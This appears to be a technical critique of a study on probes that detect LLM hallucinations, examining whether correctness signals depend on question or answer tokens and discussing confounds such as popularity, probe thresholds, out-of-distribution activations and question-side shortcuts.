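The low flip rate of answer-anchored answers suggests that the probe doesn't detect whether these answers fit the question. For example, it might rate "It is Columbia" as right whether the question asks for the capital of South Carolina or Georgia. The probe may instead be responding to something that usually accompanies right answers, such as a well-known name or a fluent explanation. Such a signal can predict errors fairly well across a benchmark but still fail whenever a plausible answer belongs to a different question.

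### Running the answer without its question

The knockout leaves words like "What", "of" and the question mark in place. To see whether answer-anchored verdicts depend on anything in the question, the team deleted the whole question, ran the model on the answer alone, and gave the resulting activations to the probe. In the South Carolina example, the input now starts with "It is Columbia, a hub for government, culture, and education".

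The probability shifted substantially for question-anchored answers but hardly at all for answer-anchored ones. The scales extend to about 60 points for the four Llama models and about 80 for the two Mistral models. Luo and colleagues conclude that the answer-anchored signal comes mainly from the answer itself.

Both interventions remove the subject and the property, so we would expect them to agree on most answers. The answer-only run adds evidence that the stability of most answer-anchored verdicts does not depend on the leftover question words, including any unmarked clues such as "Titanic".

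The result does not by itself support the team's claim that the probe "continues to detect hallucinations" without the question, because a stable verdict can still be wrong. If a probe labels nearly every answer about an obscure subject as wrong, deleting the question may leave all of its verdicts unchanged, including the mistaken ones. An AUROC for the answer-anchored group alone, calculated from the answer-only activations, would measure how well the probe detects hallucinations from the answer.

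The answer may also repeat part of the question. If a model writes "The capital of South Carolina is Columbia", the probe can still compare the city with the state after attention to the question is cut. Its prediction would count as answer-anchored even though it depends on information from the question.

### Other probe positions, activations and models

The team repeated the knockout with probes at three positions: the final token of the answer, the last exact answer token, and the token just before the exact answer. At each position, they trained separate probes on the outputs of the attention sublayer and the MLP. All six combinations gave the same general pattern in the six base models, with one group of answers shifting a lot and the other barely shifting.

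The result for the token just before the exact answer is hard to reconcile with the team's explanation. In the South Carolina example, that token is "is". The causal mask hides "Columbia" from it, so a probe there has to predict whether the answer will be correct before the model has written it. Once the experimenter blocks attention to the exact question tokens, the activations at "is" can reflect only "What is the", "of", the question mark and "It". Yet at this position too, the probe's prediction stays the same for some answers.

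Those verdicts can't rest on evidence from the word "Columbia". They might reflect the form of the question, or a default towards "wrong" on a benchmark where most answers are wrong. An introduction such as "The capital of South Carolina is" would give the probe more information, but "It is" gives it almost none. So an unchanged verdict shows that the probe did not need attention from the exact question tokens, but it doesn't show that the probe found its evidence in the answer, which the name "answer-anchored" implies.

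The flip rates also fit this account. For probes on the final token, the plot scales for token patching reach about 80% in every base model. For probes just before the exact answer, they reach only 40% to 60% in 11 of the 12 plots. Changing South Carolina to Georgia creates no visible mismatch at "is", because the wrong city comes later. The activations there resemble those of a model that is about to name Georgia's capital. If the model can name it correctly, there is little reason for the probe's output to change.

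Instruction tuning made no obvious difference to the knockout results. The scales for the four instruction-tuned models extend to between −60 and −100 points, similar to the base models' scales. The two Qwen3 models showed the same pattern with all six combinations of position and activation, on scales that extend to −80 or −100. Luo and colleagues do not say whether these models wrote out any reasoning before their answers. If they did, the reasoning probably repeated the question's subject, and the probe could still have drawn on that after the block. The team reports token patching and the answer-only run only for the base models, so the knockout is the only evidence for instruction-tuned and reasoning models.

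Even when every probe shows the same overall pattern, probes can differ in how they label an individual answer. Cutting the attention might change the prediction for "Columbia" from a probe at layer 12 but not from one at layer 20, which would make the same answer question-anchored for the first probe and answer-anchored for the second. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so with three positions and two kinds of activation, one answer can receive up to 192 separate labels. Orgad and colleagues also found that probes transfer poorly between datasets, so a probe trained on TriviaQA might label PopQA answers differently from one trained on PopQA.

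Luo and colleagues do not report how often the labels agree across layers or positions, so a label can only be taken to describe an answer together with one particular probe. It would be reasonable to treat the label as a property of how the model processed the answer if most answers kept the same label for nearly every probe. But if the labels changed often, the average curves could look the same at every layer even though each group contained different answers.

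## How dependence varies across four benchmarks

Luo and colleagues found the contrast between question-anchored and answer-anchored answers on all four benchmarks: PopQA, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. They did not report how many answers belong to each group, so their results don't show on which benchmark the correctness signal depends most on the question.

### Results for three models

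The table again approximates each chart's largest value by the last mark on its axis. All four benchmarks share that axis, so the largest value could belong to any of them.

| Measurement | Result on all four benchmarks | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the probe's probability under knockout | Large for question-anchored answers, close to zero for answer-anchored ones | −80 points | −80 points | −80 points |
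| Verdicts that flip when the subject changes | More among question-anchored answers | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Shift in the probe's probability without the question | Large for question-anchored answers, small for answer-anchored ones | 60 points | 60 points | 80 points |
| Accuracy of the model's answers | Higher for question-anchored answers | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The accuracy charts run from 0 to 100%, so their axes don't indicate how large the gap is. For the two Llama models, the axis is shorter for the answer-only run than for the knockout. The knockout charts include a probe at every layer, and their axes have to fit the most affected one, while the answer-only charts have a single bar for each group and benchmark. The shorter axis therefore doesn't show that deleting the question has less effect than blocking it.

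### Why the group sizes matter

Suppose that 10% of the answers on one benchmark are question-anchored and that the block shifts their probabilities by 80 points on average. On a second benchmark, 60% are question-anchored and the average shift is 50 points. If answer-anchored answers don't move at all, the average shift over all answers is 8 points on the first benchmark and 30 on the second. The probe therefore depends on the question much more on the second benchmark, even though question-anchored answers shift more on the first.

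The group sizes would follow from the accuracy results if Luo and colleagues had also published each model's overall accuracy. Let $s$ be the share of question-anchored answers, $a_Q$ and $a_A$ the accuracy of the two groups, and $a$ the accuracy of all answers together. Then

$$a = s\,a_Q + (1-s)\,a_A \quad\text{and so}\quad s = \frac{a - a_A}{a_Q - a_A}$$

If question-anchored answers were 60% accurate, the other answers 20%, and all answers together 30%, a quarter of the answers would be question-anchored. The paper and its appendix report neither $s$ nor $a$ for any benchmark, so readers cannot rank the benchmarks by how often the probe's prediction depends on the question.

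The saliency histograms for TriviaQA and Natural Questions can't fill this gap. Saliency falls towards zero for answer-anchored examples, but also when the probe is confident and right, so the area under the peak near zero isn't a reliable estimate of the answer-anchored share.

### Accuracy and popularity

The team attributes the difference between the two groups to whether the model has stored the relevant fact. They argue that the correctness signal mostly depends on information from the question when the model has stored the fact, and comes from patterns in the answer when it hasn't. They support this with measurements of accuracy, the subject's popularity, and how often the model answers that it doesn't know.

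Question-anchored answers were more accurate on all four benchmarks. Luo and colleagues plot accuracy against the probe's layer, because a probe at another layer may put the same answer in the other group. The answers stay the same across layers, so the curves can rise or fall only when answers change groups. Part of the accuracy gap may come from how the team defined the groups. If blocking attention from the question mostly changes the probe's verdicts from "right" to "wrong", the question-anchored group will consist mainly of answers that the probe had rated as right.

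The popularity results cover only PopQA and four models (the three in the table and Mistral-7B-v0.1). In all four, question-anchored answers tend to concern better-known subjects. PopQA suits this comparison because it includes many obscure people. For example, the PopQA question "What is George Rankin's occupation?" (politician) concerns someone with a popularity count of only 142, according to *ballast evalsets*, a collection of question sets that includes it. Luo and colleagues' popularity chart extends to 60,000.

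The result fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that answers about popular people more often depend strongly on attention to the subject. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that Llama-2 models pay more attention to the names of basketball players who are more popular. But *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Llama-2 models pay more attention to a particular set of tokens when a PopQA question concerns a less popular entity. These two attention results can both hold if they concern different tokens. Neither study measures whether a correctness probe depends on that attention.

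Accuracy and popularity are also not independent pieces of evidence, because models answer more accurately about popular subjects. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions about popular subjects right and 10% of those about obscure ones, whichever group the answers belong to. If popular subjects make up 80% of the question-anchored group and 30% of the answer-anchored group, the accuracies are

$$0.8 \times 60\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 50\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.3 \times 60\% + 0.7 \times 10\% = 25\%$$

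Accuracy differs by 25 points between the groups, even though the group makes no difference to accuracy among equally popular subjects. A comparison within narrow bands of popularity would show whether question-anchored answers are more accurate for some reason other than popularity. The team did not report this comparison, or popularity for the other three benchmarks.

### The "I don't know" measure

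For the third measurement, Luo and colleagues gave the model each question in a separate prompt and asked whether it could answer correctly and with high confidence from its internal knowledge, without tools or the web. They told it to reply with just YES or NO, and to choose NO if it was unsure. The "I don't know" rate is the share of questions that got a NO.

The team describes these results as consistent with the accuracy results and as a sign that models have stronger knowledge when their answers are question-anchored. This implies that models replied NO less often to the questions that received those answers. These charts also cover all four benchmarks and the six base models.

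Base models are a poor choice for this test. They may continue the prompt with something other than YES or NO, and the paper does not explain how the team counted those replies. A model may also favour one of the two words regardless of the question. A preference for NO would raise the rate in both groups without creating a difference between them, but it would make the rate a bad estimate of how much the model knows.

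Another experiment in the paper gives some idea of how well these models can assess their own answers. The team showed each model a question with its own answer, asked it to choose between "True" and "False", and used its choice to detect errors. On every benchmark, the AUROC was close to 50 on the 100-point scale, which is what guessing would give.

| Benchmark | Lowest AUROC among the six base models | Highest AUROC |
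|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 45.49 | 60.00 |
| TriviaQA | 47.61 | 51.76 |
| HotpotQA | 43.34 | 57.87 |
| Natural Questions | 51.18 | 55.52 |

One prompt is about a finished answer, and the other is about whether the model could give one. A model might recognise that a name is unfamiliar and reply NO, yet be unable to judge a particular answer. Still, the results in the table are a reason to treat the "I don't know" rate as weaker evidence than accuracy. Repeating the measurement on the four instruction-tuned models would be a better test, because they are more likely to answer the question in the prompt.

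### Predicting the group from hidden states

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a probe can predict an answer's group without the knockout. They labelled each answer by blocking attention, then trained a second probe to predict that label from the model's ordinary hidden states. For each model, they used the layer where the correctness probe works best. The table compares the AUROC of this group probe with that of the correctness probe.

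| Benchmark | Group, Llama-3-8B | Group, Llama-3-70B | Group, Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Correctness, Llama-3-8B | Correctness, Llama-3-70B | Correctness, Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 87.80 | 92.66 | 87.64 | 88.71 | 86.88 | 87.39 |
| TriviaQA | 75.10 | 83.91 | 85.87 | 77.58 | 81.59 | 81.74 |
| HotpotQA | 86.31 | 87.34 | 92.13 | 82.23 | 84.45 | 83.19 |
| Natural Questions | 78.31 | 84.14 | 84.83 | 70.20 | 74.39 | 73.60 |

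The group is clearly predictable on all four benchmarks. In each model, the group probe scores higher on PopQA and HotpotQA than on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and so does the correctness probe. Smaller differences may be noise. By a standard approximation, an AUROC near 77 has a standard error of about 2 points if 200 of 2,000 test answers are question-anchored, and about 1 point if the two groups have 1,000 answers each. The 3.2-point gap between TriviaQA and Natural Questions in Llama-3-8B would be hard to distinguish from chance in the first case but not in the second. Without the group sizes, we can't tell which case applies.

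This result shows only that the hidden states contain information that correlates with the group label. The team describes it as "self-awareness" and makes the much stronger claim that models are intrinsically aware of which mechanism they are using.

That label also depends on the choice of correctness probe, and the model never receives the probe's output. If probes at two layers put the same answer in different groups, the model would have to be aware of two incompatible facts about how it processed that answer.

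The group probe could also succeed by detecting something simpler that differs between the groups. Popularity is an obvious candidate, since Ferrando and colleagues found features in Gemma 2's hidden states that distinguish known entities from unknown ones. In the example above, where popular subjects make up 80% of one group and 30% of the other, a classifier that knows only whether a subject is popular gets an AUROC of

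$$\frac{0.8 + 0.7}{2} = 0.75$$

This is about what the group probe scored for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA. The match is a coincidence because the shares are invented, but the example shows that a probe can reach this score without any information about mechanisms. The original verdict could also explain the score, because it would predict the group well if the block mostly changes verdicts in one direction. Luo and colleagues do not compare the group probe with a classifier that has only the subject's popularity or the correctness probe's output. Such a comparison would show how much of the score these simpler signals leave unexplained.

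Even if something did remain, the model might not use it. Experimenters could test this by shifting the hidden states along the group probe's direction, as Ferrando and colleagues did with their features, and measuring whether the model's confidence or refusals change. A change would be a reason to ask what the model does with the information. For now, "the group is linearly decodable" describes the finding better than "self-awareness".

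### Different blocks on different benchmarks

The knockout removes a different amount of the question on each benchmark. PopQA's short templates leave the fewest clues unblocked, but leftover words such as "In what" can reveal the template, and therefore the type of fact, even when the subject and the property are hidden. If a model answers most questions about capitals correctly but few about birthplaces, a probe could keep rating answers about capitals as right and answers about birthplaces as wrong after the knockout. Those ratings would count as answer-anchored even though they depend partly on the form of the question.

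Questions with two entities create a larger gap in the block. GPT-4o marks only one core entity, which should be the one most central to the question. HotpotQA includes comparison questions, such as the invented example "Which state has more people, South Carolina or Georgia?" If GPT-4o marks "South Carolina", all attention links from "Georgia" stay open, so a probe at the answer "Georgia" can still receive information from the same name in the question.

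Token patching has a similar problem with such questions. Replacing "South Carolina" with "Vermont" leaves "Georgia" as the right answer, so a probe that correctly assesses the answer should give the same output. Its low flip rate would look the same as that of a probe that ignores the question.

Natural Questions has short queries, but their key words can be hard to mark. In "who got the first nobel prize in physics", the core entity is probably the prize and the relation is "got". GPT-4o is instructed to leave out modifiers, and "first" looks like one, but it limits the answer to one person. In a manual check, the team found that GPT-4o identified the subject correctly in 99.92% of cases and the property in 95.83%. They do not report these figures by benchmark, so the errors could be concentrated in the benchmarks with less regular phrasing.

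It is also unclear which answer GPT-4o was given when it marked words in a question. The prompt includes an answer and defines the central entity as the one the answer is mainly about. If this was the tested model's own answer, GPT-4o could mark different words in the same two-entity question depending on whether the answer was right or wrong, and the experiment would then block different parts of the question.

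### Questions that drop out

Luo and colleagues prompted GPT-4o up to five times for each example and kept only those in which it found the exact tokens. They do not report how many examples this removed from each benchmark, or whether they counted the 2,000 test examples before or after this step.

One of the rules may exclude long questions in particular. The team accepts marked tokens only if they are a valid substring of the question. But in two of the three worked examples for marking questions, the relation ("film directed by" and "novel authored by") joins words that a long clause separates in the original question. Such questions would pass if the team checked each word separately, but would always fail if it checked the whole phrase. Checking whole phrases would remove few PopQA questions but could remove many from TriviaQA and HotpotQA, leaving samples that are simpler than the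 benchmarks they came from.

The procedure also removes some wrong answers. GPT-4o has to return "NO ANSWER" when the model's response doesn't address the question. One worked example asks which Swedish actress won an Oscar for *Murder on the Orient Express*, and the model replies that no Swedish actress did. The reply is wrong, since Ingrid Bergman won it, but it names no actress for GPT-4o to mark, so the procedure drops the example. Such errors may be more common on TriviaQA, because quiz questions often contain a premise that a model can wrongly reject, and PopQA's templates do so less often.

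### Probes of unequal quality

In all six base models, the correctness probe scores highest on PopQA, followed by HotpotQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. In Llama-3-8B, it scores 18.5 points higher on PopQA than on Natural Questions.

A weaker probe's verdicts may change more easily. Probes of this kind add up evidence on a log-odds scale, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where a probability of 0.5 corresponds to zero. Suppose the block lowers the log-odds of "right" by 1 for two answers. A probability of 0.60 falls to about 0.36, which changes the verdict, while 0.90 falls only to about 0.77, which doesn't. Only the first answer counts as question-anchored, even though the question contributed the same amount of evidence to both.

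A probe that separates right from wrong answers poorly often gives probabilities near 0.5, so this effect would tend to make more answers question-anchored on Natural Questions than on PopQA. Clues that remain available after the block keep verdicts stable, which makes more answers answer-anchored on HotpotQA and TriviaQA. Even if Luo and colleagues had published the group sizes, a difference between benchmarks could come from the probes or the marking instead of the language model. Reporting the average change in log-odds over all answers would at least remove the influence of the threshold and the need for group sizes.

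The probes may also rely on different evidence. The team used the lowest logit (the model's raw output score) among the exact answer tokens as a simple alternative to a probe.

| Benchmark | Lowest logit, Llama-3-8B | Lowest logit, Llama-3-70B | Lowest logit, Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 85.36 | 79.96 | 87.05 |
| TriviaQA | 70.89 | 61.53 | 77.33 |
| HotpotQA | 61.28 | 62.63 | 68.08 |
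| Natural Questions | 56.50 | 52.16 | 54.40 |

On PopQA, this number predicts errors in Mistral-7B-v0.3 almost as well as the probe does (87.05 against 87.39). On Natural Questions, it is only slightly better than guessing, while the probe reaches 73.60. So the probe on PopQA may largely detect how strongly the model favoured its answer, while the probe on Natural Questions must use other information. This is consistent with Orgad and colleagues' finding that probes transfer poorly between datasets. If the two probes detect different things, their dependence on the question can differ even if the model processes the question the same way on both benchmarks.

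Token patching uses only questions that the model answered correctly, so low accuracy leaves few examples. With 2,000 test questions and 20% accuracy, there would be 400 to divide between the two groups. These 400 would also be the easier questions, and how much easier depends on the model and the benchmark.

Differences in accuracy might help explain an odd trend in the probe scores for the four Llama models. On PopQA, the score falls as the models get larger, from 94.25 for the 1B model to 90.96 (3B), 88.71 (8B) and 86.88 (70B). On TriviaQA, the 70B model has the highest score, 81.59, compared with about 77 for the other three. A small model may get PopQA questions right mainly when the subject is famous or the answer is a common one like "politician", which would make its correct answers easy to recognise. A larger model also gets some questions about obscure subjects right, so its right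 and wrong answers would look more alike. If so, the correctness signal on a single benchmark changes with model size, and PopQA results for Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-70B may not describe the same signal.

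## What a changed verdict can and cannot show

If blocking attention from "South Carolina" changes the probe's verdict on "Columbia", the original verdict depended on that attention. Luo and colleagues go further and conclude that correctness signals arise through two pathways, one from the question and one contained in the answer. But if blocking attention mostly pushes the probe towards "wrong", a single signal could produce the same two groups of answers, those whose verdicts change and those whose verdicts don't, and the reported accuracy gap between them.

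### One signal, two groups

In a hypothetical example, a probe judges 100 answers, 50 right and 50 wrong, and gets 80% of each kind correct. The knockout then makes the probe rate every answer as wrong.

| First verdict | Right answers | Wrong answers | Verdict after the block | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Right" | 40 | 10 | "Wrong" | Question-anchored |
| "Wrong" | 10 | 40 | "Wrong" | Answer-anchored |

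The verdict changes only for the 50 answers that the probe first rated as right. These answers are 80% accurate and the rest are 20% accurate, although the example contains no second pathway. Each answer's label depends only on the probe's first verdict. Popular subjects would also be more common in the question-anchored group, because models answer questions about them more accurately. If the knockout instead made the probe rate every answer as right, the accuracy gap would reverse, so the reported gap is consistent with a push towards "wrong".

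A uniform shift in log-odds can also produce one curve that falls steeply and another that stays nearly flat. Suppose the block lowers the log-odds of "right" by 4.4 for every answer. A probability of 0.90 falls to 0.10, a loss of 80 percentage points. A probability of 0.10 falls to about 0.001, a loss of only 10 points because it started close to zero, even though the question contributed the same amount of evidence in both cases.

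Such a push has a plausible explanation. Ferrando and colleagues found directions in Gemma 2's hidden states that mark unknown entities, and Cheang and colleagues found that weak dependence on the subject helps detectors catch many wrong answers. A correctness probe may therefore partly measure how much information arrived from the subject. If so, cutting the attention would make an answer about a famous person look like an answer about an obscure one. An answer that really is about an obscure person would still be judged wrong, even though that verdict also came from the question.

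### Why the other two interventions don't settle it

Token patching starts from right answers only, in the example 40 question-anchored answers and 10 answer-anchored ones. Swapping the subject makes nearly all of them wrong. If the probe then rates 80% of each group as wrong, 32 of the 40 question-anchored answers change verdict, a flip rate of 80%. Only 2 of the 10 answer-anchored answers change verdict, a flip rate of 20%, because the probe had already rated the other 8 as wrong and they cannot flip to "wrong", however closely the probe's output follows the question.

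The answer-only run has the same problem. If deleting the question pushes the probe towards "wrong", answers first rated as right will shift a lot and the others will barely move. The three interventions agree in this example because they all push in the same direction and use the same labels.

### Evidence against a single push

Three of the team's results count against this account, to different degrees.

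The two peaks in the saliency scores don't depend on the labels, since Luo and colleagues calculated saliency before blocking anything. The peaks could still come from the probe's loss, which makes saliency small wherever the probe is confident and correct. If there are two pathways, the peak near zero should contain mainly answer-anchored answers. If the loss is responsible, that peak should contain answers from both groups that the probe classified confidently and correctly. The team does not report saliency separately for the two groups.

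The controls with random question tokens are more informative because they make it unlikely that the push is a general reaction to missing attention. But we would expect the same result if a single signal reflected how much the model recalled about the subject.

The third result is that a second probe predicts an answer's group from the hidden states only imperfectly, with AUROC scores between 75 and 93 out of 100. The first verdict is a cut-off on a weighted sum of the hidden state. If the group were a copy of that verdict, a second linear probe on the same hidden state should predict it almost perfectly, given enough training data. The 2,000 training examples may well be too few for states with several thousand numbers each, but a score of 75 is still hard to reconcile with an exact copy.

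So the extreme version of the example is probably false, and a milder version fits the scores better. Suppose the block changes 40 of the 50 "right" verdicts and 10 of the 50 "wrong" ones, and that among answers with the same first verdict, whether the verdict changes is unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

| First verdict | Verdict changes | Verdict stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| "Right" | 40 answers, 80% accurate | 10 answers, 80% accurate |
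| "Wrong" | 10 answers, 20% accurate | 40 answers, 20% accurate |
| All answers | 50 answers, 68% accurate | 50 answers, 32% accurate |

The first verdict alone now predicts the group with an AUROC of 80, which is within the reported range. The groups still differ in accuracy by 36 points, and the whole difference comes from the first verdict.

### Comparing answers with the same first verdict

The most important comparison in that table is within each row, between the accuracy of answers that change verdict and those that don't. One row holds answers the probe first rated as right, and the other holds answers it first rated as wrong. If the accuracy gap disappears within each row, the labels add nothing about accuracy beyond the first verdict. If it remains, the labels do add information, though popularity or the strength of the first verdict could still explain the gap.

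The same split would fix the token patching experiment. If it included only right answers that the probe also rated as right, both groups would start with the verdict "right" and could flip only to "wrong". A large difference in flip rates would then be good evidence that the probe's dependence on the question varies between answers.

Luo and colleagues break their results down by model, benchmark, layer, token position and type of activation, but the appendix does not compare answers that had the same first verdict. The paper links to a public code repository, and the comparison would need only each answer's verdicts before and after the block and whether the answer was right.

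The knockout charts give a hint about direction, but its meaning depends on which probability they plot. In 7 of the 36 charts for base models, the scale extends to +20 points, so an average or its confidence band probably rises above zero somewhere. If the charts plot the probability of the original verdict, only the answer-anchored average can rise, because a change of verdict always lowers that probability. The rise would then come from answers already rated "wrong" receiving that verdict with higher probability, as the single-push explanation predicts. If the charts plot the probability of "right", the rise could come from verdicts changing from "wrong" to "right", which would count against that explanation.

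Even a clear result among answers with the same first verdict wouldn't establish two pathways. Dependence on the question could vary smoothly from answer to answer, and a yes-or-no label would still divide the answers into two groups. In a histogram of the change in log-odds, drawn separately for each first verdict, two peaks would support two kinds of processing, while a single peak would suggest one kind that depends on the question to varying degrees.

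### Verdicts close to the threshold

The cut-off at 0.5 can even reverse the order of two answers. In this invented example, the probe's log-odds of "right" are the sum of evidence from the question and evidence in the answer, and the block removes only the evidence from the question.

| | Evidence from the question | Evidence from the answer | Probability of "right" before | Probability after | Label |
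|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | +2 | +2 | 0.98 | 0.88 | Answer-anchored |
| Answer B | +1 | −0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Question-anchored |

The question contributes twice as much to answer A as to answer B, yet answer B is labeled "question-anchored". Half of the evidence for answer A comes from the question, but the other half is enough to keep its verdict unchanged.

The largest average shifts that Luo and colleagues found are too big to come from answers like B, whose verdicts start near the threshold. Where the average shift is smaller, more of the changed verdicts may have started near the threshold.

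Answers like A are the more serious concern because a stable verdict can hide a lot of dependence. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result for an idealised model in which several components contribute to one decision. Replacing the activity of any single component can change the decision even when removing any single component does not. Suppose two components each contribute 0.5 to a decision's margin of 1. Removing one leaves a margin of 0.5, so the decision stays the same. Replacing its contribution with −1 makes the margin −0.5, so the decision changes. The theorem concerns the removal of model weights, not attention links, but the same arithmetic applies, because a swap can add evidence for the opposite verdict and a block can only remove support.

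Token patching is therefore the more sensitive test. Even in the answer-anchored group, it changed more verdicts than the random control did, which suggests that some of that group's verdicts depend on the question.

### Activations outside the probe's training data

Luo and colleagues trained their probes on activations from ordinary passes through the model, then applied them to activations from passes with attention blocked. Probes transfer poorly even between ordinary datasets. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that this poor transfer, together with confidently wrong answers, suggests that models' internal states often lack the information needed to separate right from wrong answers robustly. If a probe trained on TriviaQA can fail on another set of ordinary questions, it may also be unreliable on artificially altered activations.

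The problem affects interventions in general. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) tested a wide range of methods and found that they often push activations away from the values a network normally produces. Some of these changes are harmless and others "pernicious", depending on where the network's decision boundaries lie. A linear probe's raw score is $w \cdot h + b$, so if a block changes the hidden state $h$ by $\Delta$, the score changes by $w \cdot \Delta$. Even a large unnatural change therefore doesn't affect the verdict if it is at right angles to $w$, but a small one along $w$ can reverse the verdict without removing any information about correctness.

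It is possible to measure how unusual a blocked activation is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' responses, records the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of normal activations and calculates the Mahalanobis distance of an altered activation $a$:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu)}$$

The library flags activations with a distance above 2. That threshold would be far too low for a whole hidden state, because almost every ordinary activation would exceed it. For normally distributed data in $d$ dimensions, the typical distance is about $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 for the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state of Llama-3-8B. A fairer test would compare the distances of blocked activations with those of ordinary activations not used to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$.

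The library then classifies a flagged activation as pernicious if the intervention's effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the two inputs. But removing the information that a verdict depends on should also have a large effect, so the effect's size cannot distinguish a misleading intervention from a successful one. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) addresses this by giving real models extra pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts. Because the researchers know which pathways the models normally use, they can determine which interventions are misleading and use this to score detection methods.

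The random-token control in Luo and colleagues' experiment partly guards against the possibility that abnormal activations alone changed the verdict, since blocking random tokens also produces activations that never occur in normal use. The control would be stronger if blocking random tokens moved the activations as far from normal as blocking the exact tokens does.

Another useful check would be to train a new probe on the blocked activations. If it could still classify the question-anchored answers correctly, the information would have survived in a form the old probe could not use, and the changed verdict would reflect that mismatch. If the new probe also failed, there would be stronger evidence that the information was lost.

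A less disruptive intervention could avoid much of the problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* describes earlier methods that substitute activations from other inputs or choose replacement values that minimize distortion. It also cites Vaidyanathan and colleagues' finding that patching estimates contain interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original and patched activations. This is another reason to swap in only subjects of the same kind.

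### Compensation by later layers

A verdict can also stay the same because other parts of the model compensate for what the block removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer version of Chinchilla, using 1,209 factual prompts. For each layer, they calculated how much its output directly adds to the score of the model's top answer. They then replaced that output with the layer's output on other prompts and measured how far the final score fell.

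For most prompts and layers, replacing a layer's output lowered the answer's score by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though later layers also lost an input. In one example, after the output of attention layer 18 was replaced, layer 20 contributed much more than usual. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the loss. If a layer there directly adds 10 units to the answer's score, removing it lowers the score by only about 3.

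McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show why a missing effect is hard to interpret. Let $u$ be some information, $x$ a component that normally carries it (so $x = u$), and $y$ the output:

$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

An experimenter removes the component by setting $x$ to 0. If later layers always erase its contribution, then $f = -x$, and $y$ is 0 both before and after. If later layers compensate only when the component fails, then $f$ is 0 when $x = u$ and equals $u$ otherwise, so $y$ is $u$ both before and after. The intervention has no effect in either case, but the output contains the information only in the second.

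This compensation is a bigger problem for narrow knockouts, like those of Geva and colleagues, than for Luo and colleagues' knockout, which covers every layer up to the probe. With that knockout, a backup would have to rely on unmarked words in the question or on the answer itself. The verdict on "Columbia" might normally depend on the question, and on evidence from the answer only when the question is missing. In that case, the answer-only run shows that the answer is enough to keep the verdict, but not that the probe's output depends on the answer when the question is available.

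McGrath and colleagues measured the score of the next word, not a correctness signal, so how much compensation helps preserve a probe's verdict is unknown. It would help to run the opposite intervention, leaving the question intact and disrupting the evidence in the answer, for instance by replacing the phrases around "Columbia". If the verdict stays the same when either source is disrupted alone, each source is enough to support it, and calling the verdict answer-anchored would describe only one of them.

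### The question inside the answer

When an answer repeats words from the question, the probe can still use those words after the block. Two of the three sample answers in GPT-4o's instructions for marking answer tokens do this. One answer to the question of who invented the telephone begins "The telephone was invented by Thomas Edison", which puts the subject and the relation before the name. The other names the song in the question before the musical, *My Fair Lady*.

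A probe could correctly rate the Edison answer as wrong by using what the model has stored about the telephone, and the answer would still count as answer-anchored. This conflicts with Luo and colleagues' interpretation that answer-anchored signals come from patterns in the answer when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. The model may have the knowledge and retrieve it from the second mention of the subject.

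An answer that repeats the question's subject can also keep the verdict stable under token patching. Suppose the original answer is "The capital of South Carolina is Columbia", and the experimenter changes the question to ask about Georgia. The answer no longer fits the question, but it remains true, so a probe that responds to the truth of the statement will still rate it as correct. The knockout, the swap and the deletion would all lead to the label "answer-anchored" for the same reason, so their agreement would be weak evidence about whether the signal depends on the subject.

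The question can also affect the answer's wording beyond the choice of "Columbia". A model may add specific details about a subject it has learned well and write something shorter or vaguer about one it hasn't. The probe can detect these differences from the answer alone.

Luo and colleagues do not report how many answers repeat the subject. It would be simple to count them, and to rerun the knockout with the answer's own mentions of the subject also blocked. A better test would make the model reply with only the name, such as "Columbia", so that the answer could not restate the question. The choice of name would still reflect the question.

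## How much can be predicted from the question alone

When blocking attention from "South Carolina" and "capital" changes a probe's prediction, the probe was using some information from the question. That could be what the model has stored about South Carolina. If the model usually gets capitals right, it could also be something more general, such as that the question is about a capital. Someone who had seen the model's past results on capitals could make the same prediction without looking inside the model.

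In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) tried to measure how much of a probe's success comes from question-side information, which is the same for every model (such as the question's topic or format), rather than model-side information, such as whether this particular model has stored the answer. Across six datasets, a classifier that saw only the question predicted the errors of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an AUROC of 67 to 83 out of 100.

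### Three shortcuts

Some datasets list only one of several correct answers. ParaRel, a set of facts arranged by type of relation, includes a question about Daniel Bernoulli's field of work and lists only "physics" as correct, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. If Llama answers "mathematics", its answer is counted as wrong. A probe can score well by learning that answers about fields of work are usually counted as wrong. Mintaka, a dataset of questions from crowd workers, reduces this problem by including details that leave only one possible answer.

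Models are also more accurate on some topics than others. On ParaRel, Llama's accuracy is close to 0% or 100% for many topics. Suppose a model usually gets history questions wrong but usually answers questions about Abraham Lincoln correctly. A probe that has learned only to recognise history questions will still rate the model's answers about Lincoln as wrong.

The type of question also helps predict whether the answer will be correct, because a model that guesses on yes/no questions will be right about half the time. Llama answers 73% of Mintaka's yes/no questions correctly, but only 40% of its questions that ask for a number. HotpotQA's comparison questions have a similar shortcut, because they ask for either a yes/no answer or a choice between two options.

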